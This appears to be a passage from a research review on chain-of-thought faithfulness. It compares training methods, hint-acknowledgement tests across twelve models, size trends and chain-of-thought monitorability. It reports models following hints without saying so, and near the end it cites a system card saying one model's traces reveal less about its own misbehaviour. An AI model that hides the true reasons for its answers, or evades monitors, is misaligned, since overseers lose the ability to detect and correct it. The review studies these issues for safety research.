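Counterfactual simulation training, described earlier, rewards traces that help a second model predict the first model's other answers. For hints, which Hase and Potts call cues, the procedure is:

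1. Run the model on the question with and without the cue.
2. Give the second model the trace from the cued run and have it predict the answer without the cue. Also have it predict without the trace, to see whether the trace helped.
3. If the prediction from the trace is wrong, have the first model rewrite the trace to say plainly that the cue influenced it. Try up to ten times, until the second model predicts correctly.
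4. Train the first model to write the successful traces more often and the misleading ones less often, then repeat the process.

This reward doesn't depend on whether statements about the world are true or whether a document supports them. Hase and Potts report that training usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points but made the traces far better at revealing the cues. False accounts of reasoning can therefore become rarer without any improvement in the answers.

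The detection score is the geometric mean of two rates, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model identified and the share of other answers that it correctly judged not to be cue-driven. A model that attributed every answer to the cue would therefore score zero. Training beat the best prompt by 25 points for Qwen3-235B and by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. Training with rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten. Rewriting also led to higher scores on unfamiliar cues, 81% against about 67%. A smaller model trained on one set of questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets.

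These are the strongest gains in faithfulness from any of the training studies, but they concern influences that the experimenters added themselves. The gains on more general changes, described earlier, were much smaller, so the model may not have learned to report its reasoning in general.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on one measure of faithfulness improves its scores on others. Their framework, FaithMATE, described in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, samples several traces for each question and scores them with one measure. It trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, then scores the trained model on all the measures.

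They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on science and one on logic. Four of the six measures came from Lanham and colleagues' tests, which shorten, corrupt, reword or blank out the trace. The fifth was Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test. The sixth, CC-SHAP, took too much computation to train on, so they used it only for evaluation. They left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a trace acknowledges the hint.

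Training on the unlearning test improved the other measures in 47 of 55 cases. Training on one of the other measures improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Among the four tests that edit the trace, improvements carried over less reliably, in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Random changes would have produced about 36 improvements in each set. Some conflict between these tests is unsurprising, because a model passes the test with planted mistakes by changing its answer and passes the paraphrasing test by keeping it.

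The gains were also small. On the science questions, training with the blanked-out trace raised the unlearning score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning score itself, which was therefore only about 0.05.

Sun and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that the unlearning test is the better training target. A simpler explanation for some of the shared gains is that most of these tests give higher scores when answers change after researchers disrupt the trace or the knowledge behind it. Training might make answers depend more on the trace, or just make them easier to disrupt, without making the trace a better description of what influenced them. FaithMATE omits the hint test, so its results don't show whether the trained models disclosed more. Results from training for shorter reasoning also show the risk of relying on one measure, since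 some traces became worse at predicting other answers while still revealing cues.

One of their findings supports the idea that grounding can improve faithfulness indirectly. When they read the traces, they found that gains on the unlearning test came from stating relevant facts more explicitly. But they trained on the unlearning score, so this doesn't show that training on facts would raise that score. The test also works by removing facts that the trace states, so a trace that states more facts gives it more to remove.

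### Validity, internal consistency and faithfulness

**Step validity** probably improves when a model makes fewer false or unsupported claims, at least on questions where most errors are about facts or documents. Nie and colleagues reported a fall in unsupported sentences, which is good evidence of this if validity means support from the text. The evidence that the benefit extends to logic or calculation is much weaker and rests mainly on Gui and colleagues' comparison with reference solutions.

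None of these papers isolates how reducing hallucination affects **internal consistency**. Their rewards score sentences against the evidence but do not compare the trace's conclusion with the answer. If the working ends at £32 and the answer is £30, every sentence taken from the question can still be rewarded. Some improvement would still be natural, because a trace that correctly uses the right facts should argue for the right answer. Directly rewarding agreement between the conclusion and the answer has better support, from Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

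Whether reducing hallucinations improves faithfulness is still unknown. The methods that reduced false or unsupported claims were not tested for faithfulness, and none of the methods that improved faithfulness was designed to reduce such claims. RFEval's training comparison doesn't settle the question, because its score also falls when a model successfully repairs a planted error.

The missing experiment would train two copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one for its answers alone and the other for true or supported steps as well. Researchers would first confirm that the second copy hallucinated less, then run the hint, altered-document and unlearning tests on both. They would also need to compare accuracy and answer stability, since a more capable copy might follow fewer hints for reasons unrelated to its traces.

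The most informative questions would be those where the documents and the hint support the same answer. On the pen question, researchers could change the friend's figure and the price separately to see which one each copy had been using. If the second copy followed the friend's figure less often than the first, the added reward would have changed how it reached its answers. If it followed the figure just as often and still didn't mention doing so, the reward would have improved only the trace's statements about pens.

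## Evidence from comparing stronger and weaker models

Stronger models generally write sounder solutions. On IneqMath, 71% of GPT-5's correct answers came with a sound solution, compared with 13% of o1's. However, an early comparison of model sizes seemed to show that larger models describe their own reasoning less accurately.

### Larger models that need the trace less

Lanham and colleagues asked chat models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters the same questions with and without a reasoning trace, and counted how often the answer changed. Leaving out the trace is the same as cutting it off before its first sentence. This comparison ranked the tasks in much the same order as their longer tests and took much less compute.

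The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. On six of the eight, it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models did. The two exceptions were AQuA and LogiQA, the two tasks on which the largest model was least accurate without a trace. The smaller models gained little accuracy from writing a trace, so they probably could not yet use one effectively.

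To separate the effect of model size from that of difficulty, Lanham and colleagues also gave the models sums with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Answers changed less often as the models grew and, at a given size, as the sums got easier. So the effect seems to depend on how hard the question is for the particular model. A model that can add 264 and 964 in one step doesn't need to write out the working, but it may still need to when adding sixteen numbers.

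Lanham and colleagues conclude that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. This follows only if an unchanged answer is a sign of unfaithfulness, but they also accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful. For example, a model might work out the answer internally and then accurately write down how it did so.

High accuracy also limits the measure. The 175-billion-parameter model answered 96% of ARC Easy questions correctly with a trace and 96% without one, so it must have given the same correct answer both ways on at least 92% of them. The traces could therefore have changed the answer on at most 8% of questions, however accurately they described the model's reasoning.

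### Whether the measure is accuracy in disguise

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. In the Llama 2 family, with models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, larger models again depended less on their traces. Among the much smaller Pythia models, dependence on the trace rose up to 1 billion parameters and then fell. The trend was therefore not limited to one developer's models, but dependence did not always peak at 13 billion parameters.

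Bentham and colleagues noticed that weak models often prefer a particular letter. A model that always answers A gives the same answer with and without a trace, though not because it knows the answer. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, asked again without a trace, and divided one rate by the other:

corrected score = (share of answers that are the same with and without a trace) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling).

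A higher score is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning. After the correction, the apparent unfaithfulness of the weakest models largely disappeared. But the score now rose with accuracy, which explained 74% of its variance across models and benchmarks, up from 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure may be of little use for assessing faithfulness.

Part of this correlation comes from the correction itself. Here is what the formula gives for four imaginary models answering questions with four options:

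| Model | Same answer with and without a trace | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right, with or without a trace | 100% | 25% | 4 |
| Right with a trace, guesses without one | 25% | 25% | 1 |

A model that knows the answer picks it in its new position, so it chooses the same letter only a quarter of the time. Dividing by this small number gives a high score to models that know the answer without using a trace, so the score should track accuracy on easy questions. The last row shows that this link is not guaranteed. The correlation would have been weaker if many models had been accurate only because of their traces.

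The size trend held in Llama 2 with and without the correction, but the objection to the label is still sound. The trend shows how much models depend on their traces, and none of these experiments compared the content of the traces with how the models reached their answers.

Later tests on harder tasks support the explanation based on need. METR found almost no cases of a model using a complex clue without any sign of it in the trace, and Dhoot and Hao found that following hints without mentioning them largely disappeared when models had to decode the hint. Both tests included models far stronger than any Lanham and colleagues studied.

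### Twelve models and three classifiers

Hint tests allow a comparison that doesn't depend on whether the model needed its trace. For *Lie to Me*, Young gave twelve open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, then repeated them with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Leaving out the hint that only reordered the options, there were 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. In a companion study, Young applied three classifiers to these same cases:

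- **Keywords:** 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", counted as acknowledging the hint.
- **Keywords and judges:** when no pattern matched, three language models voted on whether the answer depended on the hint.
- **Sonnet:** Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case, and was meant to count a trace only if it treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

The overall rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The table lists the models by their accuracy without hints, with each model's rank under each classifier in brackets:

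| Model | Accuracy | Keywords | Keywords and judges | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90.9% | 94.4% (2) | 97.6% (2) | 89.9% (1) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 87.0% | 93.2% (3) | 96.0% (3) | 75.3% (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 91.6% (4) | 94.8% (4) | 74.8% (5) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.8% | 85.5% (5) | 91.2% (6) | 73.1% (6) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 78.4% (6) | 94.7% (5) | 84.9% (2) |
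| Qwen3.5-27B | 84.6% | 97.5% (1) | 98.9% (1) | 68.3% (7) |
| QwQ-32B | 79.0% | 55.1% (10) | 66.5% (11) | 56.3% (11) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 73.3% | 66.5% (9) | 71.9% (9) | 81.0% (3) |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 72.5% | 67.6% (8) | 75.1% (8) | 62.8% (8) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 72.4% | 37.5% (11) | 67.4% (10) | 60.9% (9) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 71.8% | 26.5% (12) | 37.1% (12) | 39.7% (12) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | 70.9% (7) | 80.2% (7) | 56.9% (10) |

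The keyword column may be unreliable. In Young's breakdown by hint type, the keyword rates are all within a point of the rates with judges added, which would put the overall keyword rate near 82%, not 74.4%.

The last two classifiers differed most on hints about what an expert thinks. The classifier with judges found an acknowledgement in 97% of these cases, and Sonnet found one in 54%. Young gives the example of a trace in which the model mentions the professor's answer, analyses the chemistry and writes that it "also" arrives at B. The keywords match, but Sonnet treats the analysis as the stated reason. The model had changed its answer to B after seeing the hint, so Sonnet's stricter standard is closer to testing whether the trace gives the real cause. A mention might be enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present.

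This explains how Qwen3.5-27B could fall from first place to seventh. By Sonnet's standard, it acknowledged the expert's influence in only 24% of cases, but acknowledged the hint's influence in 96% of cases where the hint described what an automatic grader expected. The companion study treats the rankings as unstable across classifiers, which fits the table better than the description of them as stable in *Lie to Me*. The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

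Under all three classifiers, Seed-1.6-Flash scores lowest, the newer DeepSeek model scores higher than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scores higher than QwQ-32B, an older model from the same developer. The six most accurate models also score higher than the other six, except for OLMo 3.1 32B under Sonnet. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between accuracy and acknowledging hints is between 0.73 and 0.76, depending on the classifier.

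*Lie to Me* found no clear relationship between the rates measured by the Sonnet classifier and the number of parameters a model uses for each token (R² = 0.07). The two OLMo models come closest to a comparison of sizes within one family, but their order depends on the classifier. The larger model is 24 points ahead under Sonnet and 8 points behind when the judges supplement the keywords.

On this test, models that answered more questions correctly usually acknowledged hints more often, but better reasoning may not have been the cause. Less accurate models are probably less sure of their answers, and some of their switches to the hinted answer may have had nothing to do with the hint. Suppose that any change to the prompt would alter 12% of a model's answers, and that a third of the new answers happened to match the hint. That would be 4% of all questions, or about a sixth of the switches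 for a model that switched to the hinted answer on 25% of questions. The hint would not have influenced those answers, yet most of their traces would count as unfaithful. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the data can't show how often switches were unrelated to the hint.

The hints were also more explicit than those in Chen and colleagues' study, and all pointed to wrong answers. When a strong model's reasoning contradicts a hint, following the hint leaves a discrepancy to explain, whereas the answer from a correct hint can pass for the model's own conclusion. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

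Results also depend on whether the trace or the final answer is searched. In a simple keyword search, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and none of its final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned it in 98% of traces and 5% of final answers. *Lie to Me* calls this suppression, but a final answer may be too short to give any reasons. Either way, a comparison based on final answers would put two of the models that most often mention the hint in their traces near the bottom. This is a problem for comparisons with closed models whose traces are hidden.

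*Are DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models more faithful?*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that three reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than similar models without reasoning training. It tested only hints about what someone else believes. The result fits the idea that reasoning training affects how often models acknowledge hints, but reasoning models also write more text, which gives them more chances to mention a hint.

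### More traces for the same question

Majority voting can also make a model more accurate without further training. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether it makes reasoning more faithful. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 traces per problem.

Mehta scored each trace by asking the model for a number with no explanation. If this direct answer matched the trace's answer, the trace scored 0. If they differed, it scored 1 and counted as faithful. The last three columns give the average score as a percentage:

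| Model | Accuracy, 1 trace | 5 traces | 20 traces | "Faithful", 1 trace | 5 traces | 20 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% | 54% | 51% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 27% | 89% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 44% | 48% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% | 26% | 21% | 22% |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several traces. But the model writes each trace separately, and the vote doesn't change their content. Averaging over more traces should make the score more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. A jump from 27% to 89% therefore points to a problem with the data or the scoring. Claude's reported accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with 100 problems, so some responses may be missing.

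The other accuracies also look odd, because GPT-5.2 scored 99% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% on GSM8K problems in *Fragile Thoughts*. Mehta's software sometimes took the last number in a response as the answer, and may have chosen the wrong number. A misread answer will usually differ from the direct answer, so misreading can lower accuracy and raise the faithfulness score.

Even with perfect data, the score would mainly measure how often models fail without written working. DeepSeek was right on 98% of problems with one trace, and 44% of its traces changed the answer, so in at least 42% of cases the trace was right and the direct answer was wrong. That doesn't show whether the trace described how the model reached its answer. The score can even favour a mistake. In one of Mehta's examples, a trace adds 48 and 24 and gets 62, while four out of five later traces get 72. If the direct answer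 was 72, the trace with the wrong sum counts as faithful and the correct traces don't.

GSM8K is also a poor choice for this comparison. Its problems are easy for current models, which leaves little room for voting to help, and 100 of them are too few to detect small changes. The only significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's improvement with five traces. A better test would use harder problems and compare the traces that gave the winning answer with those that gave a different one, using a measure that doesn't depend on whether the answer changed.

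### Solving more without writing anything

If stronger models can answer more questions directly, any fixed set of questions will make them look less dependent on their traces. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined this ability in its own right. It found that models reason better without a trace when the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Over a text of T tokens, it is

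perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10.

A plausible reason for the link is that texts often state a result without the working. To predict the "30" in a sentence that describes the pen purchase and then gives its total, a model has to calculate the total before it writes anything. To predict such texts better, a model has to do more calculation internally.

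draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity in base models is strongly correlated with what the finished models can do without a trace. OpenAI also found that some changes of architecture improve this ability. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes its activations through the same layers several times. This would let the model carry out more successive steps of computation before it writes each token.

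OpenAI treats a model's ability to reason without writing out a chain of thought as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, which is how easily an observer can detect, for example, a model's harmful intentions. As models get better at this, one reason to expect important reasoning to appear in the text goes away, but that doesn't show that the text has become false.

Two sources offer some more direct evidence of a decline. GPT-6 Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that its traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Monitorability and faithfulness are different, but a trace that leaves out the reason for an action is both less monitorable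 and less faithful.

### Why the trends disagree

The next table puts these results beside others from earlier in the report.

| What researchers measured | Source | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer changes without the trace | Lanham and colleagues; Bentham and colleagues | Among models able to do the task, larger ones usually depend less on the trace |
| Whether the trace acknowledges a wrong hint | Young | More accurate models usually do so more often; no clear trend with size |
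| How often models silently follow a simple hint | Dhoot and Hao | Much more often for GPT-5.5 than for gpt-oss-120b |
| Whether models respond consistently to planted reasoning and it influences them | Han and colleagues | No significant link with accuracy; size trends differ between families |
| Whether explanations help predict other answers | Mayne and colleagues | No reliable trend with size |
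| Whether annotators call the trace faithful | Shen and colleagues | More often when the answer is correct, but this compares traces, not models |
| What models can do without a trace | OpenAI | Improves as base models get better at predicting text |
| How much traces reveal about misbehaviour | GPT-6 Astra's system card | Less than in earlier models |

Some of these results appear to conflict only because the studies measured different things. A model might work out that the pens cost £30 without written reasoning, but openly acknowledge a friend's figure whenever it uses that instead. Lanham and colleagues' test would rate this model unfaithful, while Young's would rate it faithful. Rankings can also change within a single test. The two OLMo models swap places when a different classifier is used on the same traces.

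Task difficulty accounts for much of the rest. Dhoot and Hao's results for simple and complex hints came from the same models, so model size and training can't explain the difference between those results. The effect of difficulty also makes it hard to compare models fairly on one set of questions, because the questions are easier for the stronger model. Researchers could instead choose different questions for each model so that all the models have the same accuracy without a trace, for example by giving larger models longer sums.

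Training can make a large difference even when model size is fixed. QwQ-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B both have 32 billion parameters, but OLMo acknowledged hints more often under all three classifiers, by 5 to 25 points. These models differ in other ways too, so experiments that retrain a single model are better evidence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. This stage made traces more consistent with the outputs and more relevant to the final answers. Hase and Potts's training also greatly increased how often traces revealed a hint's influence.

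The only fairly consistent finding about model size is that larger models can do more without writing out their reasoning. It is much less clear whether they describe their reasoning less accurately as a result, because few studies compare models that differ in size but had the same training. GPT-6 Astra's decline can't settle the question because, if reports about its design are right, it differs from its predecessors in both architecture and capability, and either difference could have made its reasoning traces less revealing.
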